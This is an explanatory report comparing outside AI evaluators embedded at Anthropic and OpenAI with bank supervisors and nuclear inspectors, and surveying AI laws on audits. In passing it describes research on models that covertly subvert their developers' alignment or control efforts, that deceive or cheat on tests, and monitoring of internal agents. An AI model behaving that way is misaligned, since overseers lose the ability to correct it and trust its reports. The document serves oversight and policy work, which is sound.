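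Accenture, a large consulting firm, has a broader technical assignment. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture is the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, and that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, is leading the work. The planned work includes evaluating models, assessing whether they behave as intended, testing their safeguards, and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, and Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its work.

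Most of this work is testing. An evaluator who has broken a model's safeguards would have a lot to tell a release meeting, but could finish the assignment without learning how the meeting used the findings. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic described a broader role for embedded evaluators, who would be able to observe training, speak with staff, and examine how the company builds and deploys models. The only observation this describes is of models in training. An evaluator examining how Anthropic deploys a model could reasonably ask who approved the deployment and on what evidence, but the company would be answering after the decision. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding.

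### Four pilots at OpenAI

A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, OpenAI introduced four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It said it would give them some of the resources its own researchers use, "based on what each evaluation needs". According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, these may include model checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in its training), the company's code, the data it uses to train and test models, its monitoring tools, technical documents, and conversations with the staff who did the work.

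OpenAI starts with a question and gives outsiders the access they need to answer it, whereas Anthropic gave METR roughly the access that an existing team has. OpenAI's method is easier to keep secure because each outsider sees less, but it is less likely to find a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive the people who build them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months. They will look for subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developers' attempts to align or control it. OpenAI set out four claims for Apollo to assess: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that anyone monitoring a model's reasoning could detect it. Apollo will publish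 two reports. The limits on its access are fairly wide, since OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risk or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.)

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures the company's tests may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run, and will have samples of the model's checkpoints, its behaviour during training and testing, and the monitoring records. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on an assessment of monitoring, but not on its scope. In a footnote that Mother Jones highlighted, OpenAI conceded that the work on the training run was "less expansive" than an assessment METR had proposed in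 October.

OpenAI tests its models for deception, manipulation and cheating after their main training, and Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will examine how well these tests capture such behaviour. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work from early December. Transluce's staff will have access to a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, along with selected evaluations, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and safety case documentation. They can ask for more, and Transluce will later publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

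Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its researchers will help monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour. They will publish some of what they learn, but OpenAI says the main audience is its own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and it is hard to see as oversight of OpenAI's decisions, even if it improves the models.

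### Approved contacts and no Slack

OpenAI controls whom the assessors may talk to. According to Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI approves a list of employees for Apollo in advance. If someone who isn't on the list approaches an Apollo researcher, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. That helps assessors who already know whom to ask for, but a junior engineer with a worry still couldn't discuss it with them without the company knowing beforehand.

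The engineer would also have the recent firings at OpenAI in mind. According to Mowshowitz, the company fired three safety researchers who were closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, apparently over how they shared information with outside collaborators. Whether or not OpenAI was right to fire them, their former colleagues have a reason to be careful around evaluators.

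Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff message each other. As far as the published terms show, the assessors can't attend the meetings either. Slack access matters more to people who can't attend, because they might be able to reconstruct a good part of the argument from the messages.

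Critics say that OpenAI has gone back on Altman's September promise of employee-like access. Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers, had been the company's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. He called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, said that during his last week at the company he heard outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why the negotiations were taking place at all, given what Altman had promised. Transluce, which agreed to the terms and has every reason to keep a good relationship with OpenAI, also writes that its access "is not comparable" to that of an employee, so the criticism doesn't come only from former employees who may well be bitter about losing their jobs.

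OpenAI answers that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time and will share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. A company has good reason to begin slowly when it gives unfamiliar outsiders access to unreleased models, and Anthropic also starts new partners on narrow terms. But OpenAI already knew METR, and Anthropic had given METR much more access a month earlier, also without an agreed standard.

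Mowshowitz also criticizes the four pilots because none has the task of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first task on Amodei's list. This criticism matters more for decision meetings. Even with more contacts and a Slack account, an assessor assigned to study one training run would have no particular reason to ask how the Safety Advisory Group reached its last recommendation.

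The pilots are also short. Take again the imaginary developer that holds 40 safety decision meetings a year, of which three depart from its policy, and suppose that it let an evaluator into every meeting for as long as a pilot lasted. If the three bad meetings fall at random through the year, the chance that at least one takes place during a six-week stay is

1 − (46/52)³ ≈ 0.31.

For a four-month stay, the chance of being there for at least one of the three is 1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 0.70. An evaluator with the ongoing access that Amodei described would be there for all three.

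### What an evaluator hears and what it may publish

Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, as Mowshowitz quotes it, Apollo can publish information based on discussions with employees only if OpenAI attests to it (formally confirms it) or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer on the approved list tells an Apollo researcher that staff began using a model internally before its tests were complete. Apollo can ask OpenAI to confirm this. If it has both the test results and the usage records, it can also compare their dates and publish what it finds. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the engineer's account and the records are missing, Apollo can report only that the company declined an attestation. Readers would know that Apollo had to leave something out, but not what it was about.

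There is a fair argument for the rule. People misremember, and the engineer may not know that another team finished the tests the day before. OpenAI can reasonably object to a rumour being published as a finding. But the rule would work badly if OpenAI applied it to someone who observed meetings. Test dates appear in the records, but a doubt that somebody raised aloud and then dropped may not, so the observer could publish it only if OpenAI confirmed it.

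OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce has editorial control over its report, subject to redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. It can say publicly if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction because the decision to let staff use a new model is already the one outsiders are least likely to notice.

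Even so, these terms are better than earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post before publication.

### Does anyone have a right to attend?

Of all the evaluators, Transluce has given the fullest public account of its terms. The account covers models, evaluations, transcripts, safety case documents, the approval of its staff, the handling of disputes and the rules for publication, but it does not list a right to attend any meeting. OpenAI offers all four assessors discussions with researchers and engineers, among other resources, but discussing a test with an engineer is different from hearing executives decide what to do about the result. The terms at Anthropic that Reuters, Clubic and UA.News describe also include no right to attend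 meetings. The contracts behind these announcements may go into more detail.

A team leader at Anthropic might still invite someone from METR's team to such a meeting, since the team works in the building and Anthropic has told staff to treat its members much like colleagues. This may already happen. But managers would be most tempted to withhold an invitation when the evidence was awkward, and only a right to attend would oblige the company to explain why it had kept METR out.

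Transluce does have an unusual way to get information to the people in these meetings. It can raise a dispute about access or redactions with OpenAI's executives and then with the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go to the committee directly if that fails. The committee, which oversees the leadership's decisions on releases, will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, but Transluce's terms do not entitle it to hear the committee discuss them.

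The two organisations hope to go further in early 2027. OpenAI describes a follow-on assessment of about eight weeks that would give Transluce more models, deeper access to the alignment evaluations, and "information on how evaluation results inform model release decisions", as quoted by Mowshowitz. Nothing else in OpenAI's announced plans comes as close to a safety decision meeting. But "information" could mean attending meetings, interviewing staff or receiving a two-page memo, and Transluce says the details are not final. If it received only a memo, Transluce would rely on the company's own account of its decisions, as auditors always have.

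For now, evaluators follow decisions through documents and conversations, but there can be far too many documents. When two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit organisation investigated the Hugging Face attack, they spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that what the agents produced was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as Mother Jones reports. In a safety decision meeting, people who know the material choose the few items that matter. An observer could use those choices as a guide to the documents and check in the documents whether the choices were sensible.

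The table sets the arrangements side by side. "None reported" means that accounts of the terms mention no such right.

| Arrangement | Access to systems | Access to staff | Right to attend safety decision meetings | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, ongoing | Roughly that of the internal risk teams, without customer data, privileged information or, usually, model architecture | Six METR staff on site; Anthropic encourages employees to share information | None reported | No veto; redactions in defined categories, which METR may dispute publicly |
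| SecureBio at Anthropic, one chapter of a report | Limited to what the review needs | None reported | None reported | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Accenture and Faculty at Anthropic, early stage | More limited than METR's | Anthropic says embedded evaluators may speak with staff | None reported | More limited than METR's |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems | An approved list; others on request | None reported | Two reports; redactions of confidential information; attestation for what employees say |
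| METR at OpenAI, length not reported | Samples and records from one large training run | None reported beyond OpenAI's general offer of discussions | None reported | Reports after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | A handful of models, selected evaluations, transcripts and safety case documents | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | None listed in its published terms | Editorial control, subject to redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
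| Goodfire at OpenAI, length not reported | "Deep access" to models and systems, which OpenAI has not defined publicly | Works with OpenAI's researchers | None reported | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

### What METR asked for

On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed norms for developers that host embedded evaluators. According to the Reuters report in NDTV, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and transparency about redactions and limits on access.

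Anthropic's terms match most of this. METR can publish without approval, dispute redactions in public, and describe the limits of its access, which it has said it will do. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the team, though it is unclear from the reports whether it guarantees that these conversations stay private. OpenAI does well on transparency, since Apollo Research and Transluce can both explain publicly what they were unable to examine. Apollo treats this as an essential part of its agreement. OpenAI falls well short on private interviews, because employees outside the approved list cannot have a substantive conversation with Apollo without the company's knowledge.

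Another METR proposal from October concerns how to assess the alignment of unreleased models. In the passage Mother Jones quotes, METR wrote that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions. This is a clearer account of "employee-like" access than Altman or Amodei gave, because it specifies the kind of employee. That employee is a researcher, though, and researchers do not usually attend the meetings where executives approve a release.

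Reuters' summary of the 14 October norms does not include attendance at meetings either. METR may have thought private interviews more valuable, or easier to obtain. But if developers adopt its norms as the industry standard, they could fully meet that standard without letting outside observers into a safety decision meeting.

### Reports since October

Since the embedded team arrived, METR has published two reviews of Anthropic's August Risk Report, one on 20 October about the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings and one on 5 November about the risks of automated research and development. METR does not attribute either to the embedded team. The October review came out five days after Anthropic announced the arrangement, so METR had probably done much of the work on it under its earlier terms.

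Both reviews also came after the decisions they concern. Amodei's essay of 12 September already linked to a redacted version of the Risk Report, so METR's comments became public at least five weeks later in one case and more than seven in the other. A late review can still improve the next report, but it can't change a decision the company has already acted on. The main thing an observer with a right to ask questions could do is change a decision before the company acts on it.

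At OpenAI, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the company's system for monitoring its internal agents. METR published the results on 22 October, before OpenAI had announced the four pilots. The first reports from the pilots will take longer. If Transluce starts in early December as planned, its six weeks will end in mid-January.

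Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and some non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from AI agents working inside each company. The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no company had redacted anything further that was important to its conclusions. This access to models was useful, but METR could have had all of it without meeting anyone who approves their use.

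Elon Musk's xAI was not among the four participants. It later accepted the principle of independent evaluation by signing the White House Accord, along with Google, Meta and others. A company can honour that principle by letting testers use its models remotely, without any outsider working in its offices.

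## How do government supervisors sit in at banks and nuclear plants?

Anthropic cites bank supervision as the precedent for its embedded evaluators. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that banking "sometimes involves regulatory 'supervisors' embedded along with employees", and the company repeated the comparison when it admitted METR's team in October. According to Clubic, Anthropic reasons that a large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators put examiners inside the bank to catch risk-taking that could threaten the public. Anthropic concedes that the parallel is imperfect.

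The comparison with bank supervision combines two different practices, working on site and sitting in on meetings. US regulators have long stationed examiners at the largest banks year-round, and those examiners learn mostly from files and interviews. European supervisors generally work from their own offices, but some sit in on board meetings. The European practice is probably more relevant to placing an observer in an AI company's safety meetings.

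### The German right to attend and speak

A German bank typically has a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board of non-executives, which oversees it. Section 44 of the German Banking Act allows BaFin, the country's financial supervisor, to send representatives to meetings of a bank's supervisory bodies and to its shareholders' meetings, according to the English translation in the Deutsche Bundesbank's *Gesetz über das Kreditwesen*. The bank must let them attend and speak.

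BaFin can also make the bank call such a meeting and announce the subjects for decision. At a company such as Anthropic, whose procedure requires no meeting, an observer without these powers could have nothing to attend.

The representatives may speak but not vote, and the provision doesn't mention the management board, where executives run the bank from day to day. To learn about executives' decisions, BaFin relies on a wider power to demand information and documents from the bank, members of its governing bodies and its employees, and to inspect the bank even without a special reason. At an AI developer, the German rule would let an official attend meetings of the board committee that oversees releases, but not the meeting where the chief executive approves a release.

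That translation predates a reform of 1 April 2026. CMS's *BRUBEG*, a law firm's briefing on the changes, describes much stronger powers of investigation. Officials can now search a bank's premises, normally with a court order, when there are signs that a breach of the Act is obstructing an inquiry, and they can seize evidence. Employees must keep answering questions after they leave the bank. CMS mentions no change to the right to attend meetings. But section 44, subsection 5, which used to contain the power to convene a meeting, now contains the power to search, so the provisions on meetings have probably moved.

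CMS explains that before the reform, BaFin had no effective remedy when a bank deliberately withheld documents, and often could not verify that the documents it received were complete. Its right to attend board meetings had evidently not solved these problems.

### What supervisors watch for in a boardroom

The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, attends their board meetings only occasionally. Reuters' *ECB supervisors to attend some bank board meetings to raise concerns* (2016) quotes Danièle Nouy, then the ECB's top supervisor, saying that supervisors might observe all or part of a meeting, or come to present something, such as the result of their review of the bank.

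As vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, Elderson (2023) gave a fuller account in *Treading softly yet boldly*. Supervisors "silently observe" a board or committee and note which subjects cause tension, which ones the members neglect, and whose opinion carries the most weight in decisions. They look for constructive challenge, by which he means that members ask probing questions and test each other's assumptions, but they often don't find it. One reason is a dominant chief executive. Elderson imitates one who thanks the board for its attention, assumes everybody agrees and moves to the next item, so the minutes would record agreement.

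Even when supervisors say nothing in the meeting, the ECB's governance assessments lead to specific requirements and recommendations, which the bank has to carry out over a set period. ECIIA's *Good governance in a changing environment* adds that findings from these assessments, including the occasional board visit, feed into the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process, the ECB's regular examination of each bank.

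Some critics say supervisors are trying to take control from management. Elderson answers that the visits are "targeted and limited", and that the ECB has never sought to take part regularly or to influence what a board decides. A harder objection to answer is that a board may behave better because its supervisor is in the room. The Federal Reserve's transcripts suggest that people at least prepare more when they expect an audience. Yet supervisors often saw no constructive challenge even when the board knew they were there, so there was presumably no more of it at those banks' ordinary meetings.

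Outsiders can't easily tell how often the ECB attends bank board meetings. Kohl (2023), in *ECB Attendance at Bank Board Meetings*, asked it for a list of the meetings it had attended since 2015, with notes and correspondence. The ECB replied that it decided case by case and had no central register, and it cited its duty of professional secrecy. Kohl narrowed his request, and they eventually settled on a sample case from one unnamed German bank. Without a register, the ECB itself would have trouble telling whether the boards it observed improved more than others.

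### How the Dutch central bank studies a decision

De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, uses observation as one part of a longer investigation. It began supervising behaviour and culture in 2010, after concluding that the financial crisis had less to do with inadequate governance structures than with how boards behaved within them. VoxEU's *Supervising culture and behaviour at financial institutions* reports 52 examinations in the programme's first years, 20 of them at banks and the others at insurers, pension funds and trust offices. DNB hired organisational psychologists to help.

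DNB's *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*, a 2015 handbook for other supervisors, explains the method. The examiners usually choose one strategic decision, such as a merger or a new product, and read the minutes and planning documents around it. They meet the management board to explain their work, then ask each member to complete a self-assessment. They rely mainly on interviews, in which they ask what a person's formal role in the decision was and what the person actually did. They compare the answers with documents, surveys and what they observe in meetings, because any one method can mislead on a sensitive subject.

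Board members do not always welcome this, and some have returned a curriculum vitae instead of the self-assessment, or a letter saying they didn't understand the questions. At one institution, the examiners noticed that board members kept using the word "respect", and asked each of them what it meant. The members were still getting to know each other, and DNB judged their politeness a risk because it kept them from criticising each other plainly. Someone who observed only one of their courteous meetings might well have rated the board highly.

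DNB admits that people rarely tell a supervisor what is really going on until they trust that supervisor, and that compulsory supervision makes trust harder to build. One board member called it "a charged relationship". DNB tries to ease the tension by acknowledging it at the first meeting, and reports that interviewees are often surprised by how much they share.

More than half of the boards DNB assessed had serious cultural problems, such as dominant chief executives with docile colleagues, or informal decision-making that left the formal organisation with little to do. DNB chooses institutions partly because it already has concerns about them, so the figure doesn't describe boards in general. It reports its findings confidentially to the institution, and in a number of cases board members lost their jobs as a result.

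Evidence that the programme works comes mainly from people with a stake in it. A consultancy interviewed board members from nine institutions, along with experts and officials, and reported positive reactions. More than a decade after the programme began, *From reflex to reflection*, by DNB's own researchers, concluded that behaviour at banks had improved but that boards still needed to spend more time on reflection. However, Dutch banks had many other reasons to change after 2008.

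### Inspectors who live with the plant

The examiners Anthropic has in mind are closer to those at the largest US banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve both assign teams to individual large banks, and OCC examiners have long had desks inside them. They read the papers that go to the board, question managers, test samples of the bank's work and report their findings to the directors. Federal law lets OCC examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. They may meet the board, but mostly to give it information.

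Nuclear inspectors see more of the daily work at the sites they supervise. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. Six weeks after the accident at Three Mile Island, John Davis, the NRC's acting head of inspection, asked the commissioners to require plant owners to give these inspectors an on-site office and immediate access (Davis, 1979, *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 and 70*).

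The present rule, 10 CFR 50.70, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires the owner to provide a rent-free office with heating, light and cleaning, convenient to the plant, where nobody can see or overhear what happens inside. For a site with one reactor, the rule suggests 250 square feet, about 23 square metres. Once inspectors have shown identification and met the security, radiation and safety rules, they get "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". A copy on CustomsMobile, checked in February 2026, has the same access wording.

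The NRC therefore had employee-like access long before AI companies began to promise it, and its arrangements include details that the companies' promises lack. For example, the private office gives workers somewhere to talk if they want to report a problem. OpenAI's list of approved contacts for Apollo Research makes such conversations harder.

At a power reactor, the owner must also make sure that its staff and contractors don't warn others that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to. An unannounced inspector is more likely to see work as people normally do it. An observer at a scheduled meeting can't have that advantage, which is a reason to let the observer walk around between meetings.

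The rule opens the plant's "records, premises, activities" to inspection. It doesn't mention meetings, but inspectors' access to them comes largely from the right to go where employees go. In practice, NRC residents follow the state of the plant by reading control-room logs, walking around the site and listening in on the daily meeting where managers plan the work. They also follow how the plant handles faults that its staff have reported. Unlike someone who visits a board every quarter, an inspector might hear at the morning meeting that a pump is vibrating, go and look at it, and hear the next morning whether anybody has done anything about it.

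### When the supervisor starts to defer

Capture happens when a supervisor comes to serve the interests of the company it supervises. It can occur without bribery, because an examiner who depends on a bank's staff for information, sees them every day and may eventually want a job there has several small reasons to avoid conflict with them.

In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises some of Wall Street's largest firms, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine what had gone wrong in its supervision before the financial crisis. His interviews inside the New York Fed revealed a culture in which people sought consensus, hesitated to contradict their superiors and deferred too readily to the banks. The official inquiry into the crisis later published his report. Interviews can't establish how many bad decisions this deference caused, but the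 criticism carries some weight because it came from people who knew the institution well and were speaking to a reviewer it had chosen.

The public heard something similar in recordings made by Carmen Segarra, who joined the New York Fed in 2011 and examined Goldman Sachs for about seven months. She secretly recorded some 46 hours of meetings and conversations before the Fed dismissed her in 2012. The news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* broke the story in 2014. Segarra had concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and said her superiors pressed her to change the finding. The recordings also cover a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander, which a senior supervisor privately called "legal but shady". After the examiners questioned Goldman about the deal, one worried that the firm might become less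 willing to disclose such things.

The New York Fed rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision and said it had fired Segarra because of her performance. A judge dismissed her lawsuit in 2014 on a legal point, without deciding who was right about Goldman. Segarra recorded only one team and chose when to record, so the recordings can't prove that the whole institution was captured. They do show examiners worrying about their access to information, even though the law requires the bank to provide it. An evaluator who is there only at the company's invitation has more reason to worry about access.

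Regulators usually rotate supervisors to keep them from growing too close to the companies they oversee. US bank regulators limit how long a lead examiner stays with one large bank, usually to about five years, and the NRC has long capped a resident inspector's stay at one site at about seven. These limits are simple to apply, but each replacement has to learn the bank or plant from scratch and may rely more on the company's explanations in the meantime. After a panel of foreign supervisors reviewed its work in 2013, the OCC promised to rotate examiners more widely and to consider stationing fewer of them inside banks. Examiners who work from the regulator's office spend less time socializing with bank staff, but they also hear less by chance.

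It is hard to measure whether any of this reduces capture, because regulators changed so much else after the crisis. The best related evidence comes from smaller banks. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many US banks on a fixed schedule. In 2014, the economist Sumit Agarwal and three colleagues compared the ratings they gave the same banks and found that federal supervisors were nearly twice as likely to lower a bank's rating. The study compares agencies, so it doesn't show what happens when one agency rotates its own staff, but it does suggest that a second, separately managed examiner will notice or report things that the first does not.

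AI developers would find rotation difficult for now, because few outside organisations can do the work and METR is one of the most experienced. If Anthropic and OpenAI both used METR indefinitely, swapping individual staff would help less than bringing in a second organisation every other year.

### Testing the comparison

The German supervisor, BaFin, has strong powers over a bank that ignores it. Under the translated Act, if a bank's obligations to its creditors are in danger, BaFin can give its managers instructions, stop them from working or close the bank to customers. It can also appoint a special representative, at the bank's expense, to take over the powers of a governing body. The 2026 reform added daily penalties for persistent breaches, which can run for up to six months and reach €50,000 a day for an individual or 5% of average daily net turnover for a company. CMS calculates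 that a bank with a turnover of €1 billion could pay about €25 million in total.

METR's team at Anthropic has no such powers, so it can't order the company to delay a release or answer a question. A bank's board has reason to take a silent supervisor seriously because the supervisor's agency can give the board orders afterwards. If an AI developer copied only the silent visits, its executives could hear the observers' concerns and change nothing.

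Under the German rule reproduced in gesetze.legal's *§ 9 KWG*, supervisors may not disclose or exploit a bank's business secrets without authority, even after they leave the service. EU law also binds the ECB to professional secrecy, and US law lets a bank show its supervisor privileged documents without waiving privilege towards others. Banks can therefore be fairly open with supervisors, while the public learns little about any particular bank. Embedded evaluators at AI developers rely on contracts rather than laws like these, and have less access to sensitive material.

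Bank supervisors can privately compel changes, so banks have a reason to respond to them even though they keep quiet in public. METR has no such power over Anthropic, but it may publish its findings, which also gives the company a reason to respond. If a developer cited bank supervision to justify strict confidentiality without accepting anything like the supervisor's powers, the observer could neither compel changes nor publish findings.

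Banking also has better standards. Supervisors can compare a bank's capital and liquidity with numerical requirements, and Elderson cites international principles and EU law that call for them to assess governance and culture too. Evaluators at AI developers don't yet have agreed standards like these. But judging a board's behaviour, the part of bank supervision most like observing a safety meeting, is also the least settled. Elderson admits that it is more subjective than checking a bank's capital. DNB began this work amid scepticism from its own staff, and published a handbook five years later. Supervisors developed their method by watching boards, so a lack of standards is a poor reason to keep observers out of AI developers' meetings, though it is a good reason to be modest about early conclusions.

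"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag after Anthropic let in METR's team. He argued that the comparison with banks counts against Anthropic, because large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and processes that have been examined for decades. METR's six people have an employee's access and so receive as many documents as an employee. Krell expects them to spend most of their time keeping up while they try to design their own evaluations. He wants the number of embedded staff to grow as the models become more capable.

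Krell is probably right about auditing the whole company. But the number of people is a poor guide by itself. The NRC's rule on office space is written for a single-reactor site with one full-time inspector, a part-time secretary and visiting specialists. One resident can be useful there because the plant's licence and technical rules already specify much of what counts as safe operation, and the NRC can send experts when something looks wrong. METR's six have to work out for themselves what a safe training run would look like, and they have no large public agency to support them.

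Attending meetings would take up little of the team's time. If the imaginary developer held 40 safety decision meetings a year, and each took two working days to read the papers, attend and write a note, the total would be 80 days, well under half of one person's working year. Checking whether the test results presented at those meetings were sound would take far longer, and a team of six would be too small to do it all.

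## What would let an official or auditor attend at an AI developer?

Bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors can enter the places they supervise because the law requires owners to admit them. As of December 2026, no AI law in force appears to give an official or auditor a similar right to attend meetings at an AI developer. Lawmakers have mostly required developers to publish documents, report incidents and, in a few places, hire auditors. The closest thing to a right of attendance is at OpenAI, and it came from two state attorneys general using their powers over charities.

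A legal right matters because outsiders who depend on an invitation have little leverage. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test Astra before release, although 20 are often necessary under a voluntary standard among evaluators. SecureBio cut back its plans and got four days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies "can almost dictate terms" and that only a legal mandate would change this.

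| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Right to attend meetings | Access to documents and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | None | The European Commission can demand documents, information and access to the model |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | None | Signatories report to the Commission on each of their riskiest models |
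| California SB 53 | In force | None | The state receives summaries of some risk assessments, and incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | None | The state receives incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, with audits from 2028 | None reported | Auditors need records and probably interviews |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill, not enacted | None reported | Annual audits, and continuing assessment of the largest developers |
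| White House Accord | Voluntary | None | Whatever a company agrees with its auditor or evaluator |
| UK and US government testing agreements | Voluntary | None announced | Mainly access to models |
| OpenAI's agreements with Delaware and California | In effect since October 2025 | For the chair of the nonprofit's safety committee | California's attorney general gets regular meetings and information |

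### What European officials can demand

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, and stricter rules for those powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk". The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. Article 91 lets the Commission require a developer to hand over documents and information. If these are not enough, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model, appoint independent experts to help, and demand access to the model, including its source code.

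The Commission has much wider powers over large online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, it can inspect a platform's premises and interview people who consent. The AI Act's articles on general-purpose models list neither power. They do let the AI Office hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer before asking for access to a model, and officials can use it to ask about internal tests, safeguards and procedures. The developer could then describe how it reached a decision, but only after the meeting had taken place.

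The Commission may be able to secure access for an observer indirectly. If a developer offers commitments during a structured dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding. A company under investigation could offer to admit an observer to its release meetings. The offer would have to come from the company, and it is debatable whether an observer counts as a measure that reduces risk.

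The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is one way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model that poses a systemic risk. The report must explain how the company decided to go ahead, including whether any outsiders influenced the decision. The Code also calls for independent evaluators to test such models in most cases, although NPR notes that the Act itself only recommends this. European officials therefore receive a company-written account of the decision, which few other governments get.

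### State laws

California's SB 53 applies its main duties to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and whose models are trained with the most computing power. These developers must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger. State officials who find a summary too vague have no right to meet with the people who wrote it.

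SB 53 also protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers. This may help a state official more than attending meetings would, since an employee who attends every meeting can tell the official about all of them. But an employee who does so takes a considerable personal risk and can describe only the meetings they attended.

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It places a new oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which also examines banks. But the Act relies on published frameworks and reports to the state, so the office won't have the access that bank examiners have.

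Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires audits from 2028. An auditor can't check compliance without seeing records, and will usually want to talk to the staff who made them. If a company's framework says that its executives review all test results before a release, the auditor might reasonably ask to watch one of those reviews. The company could answer that signed minutes are enough, and a requirement to be audited doesn't by itself determine whether the auditor may attend.

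In 2025, California lawmakers also proposed rules for outside assessors. SB 813 proposed having state-approved private bodies certify developers' safety, and AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors. Such rules can keep out people who are unqualified or have conflicts of interest, but a registered auditor would still need some other authority to attend a meeting.

### A licensed auditor under the FRONTIER Act

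In July 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. The bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent organisations to assess developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development work if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties.

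*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter by amuseonx that is critical of the burden on new companies, describes duties that grow with the size of the developer. Large developers would publish a safety framework and have an independent auditor check each year that they followed it. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years would also retain a licensed verification organisation for ongoing assessment. That organisation would judge whether the framework, if followed as written, is good enough to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, including when the company uses a model internally.

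An assessor with this task would have a stronger case for attending than an annual auditor. A framework may leave hard cases to the judgement of a few executives, and an assessor would find it difficult to tell whether that is adequate without seeing how they make those decisions. These accounts of the bill don't mention a right for the assessor to attend. Congress could add one in a single sentence, and because Commerce would license the assessors, companies would have little basis for objecting that they were admitting unvetted outsiders.

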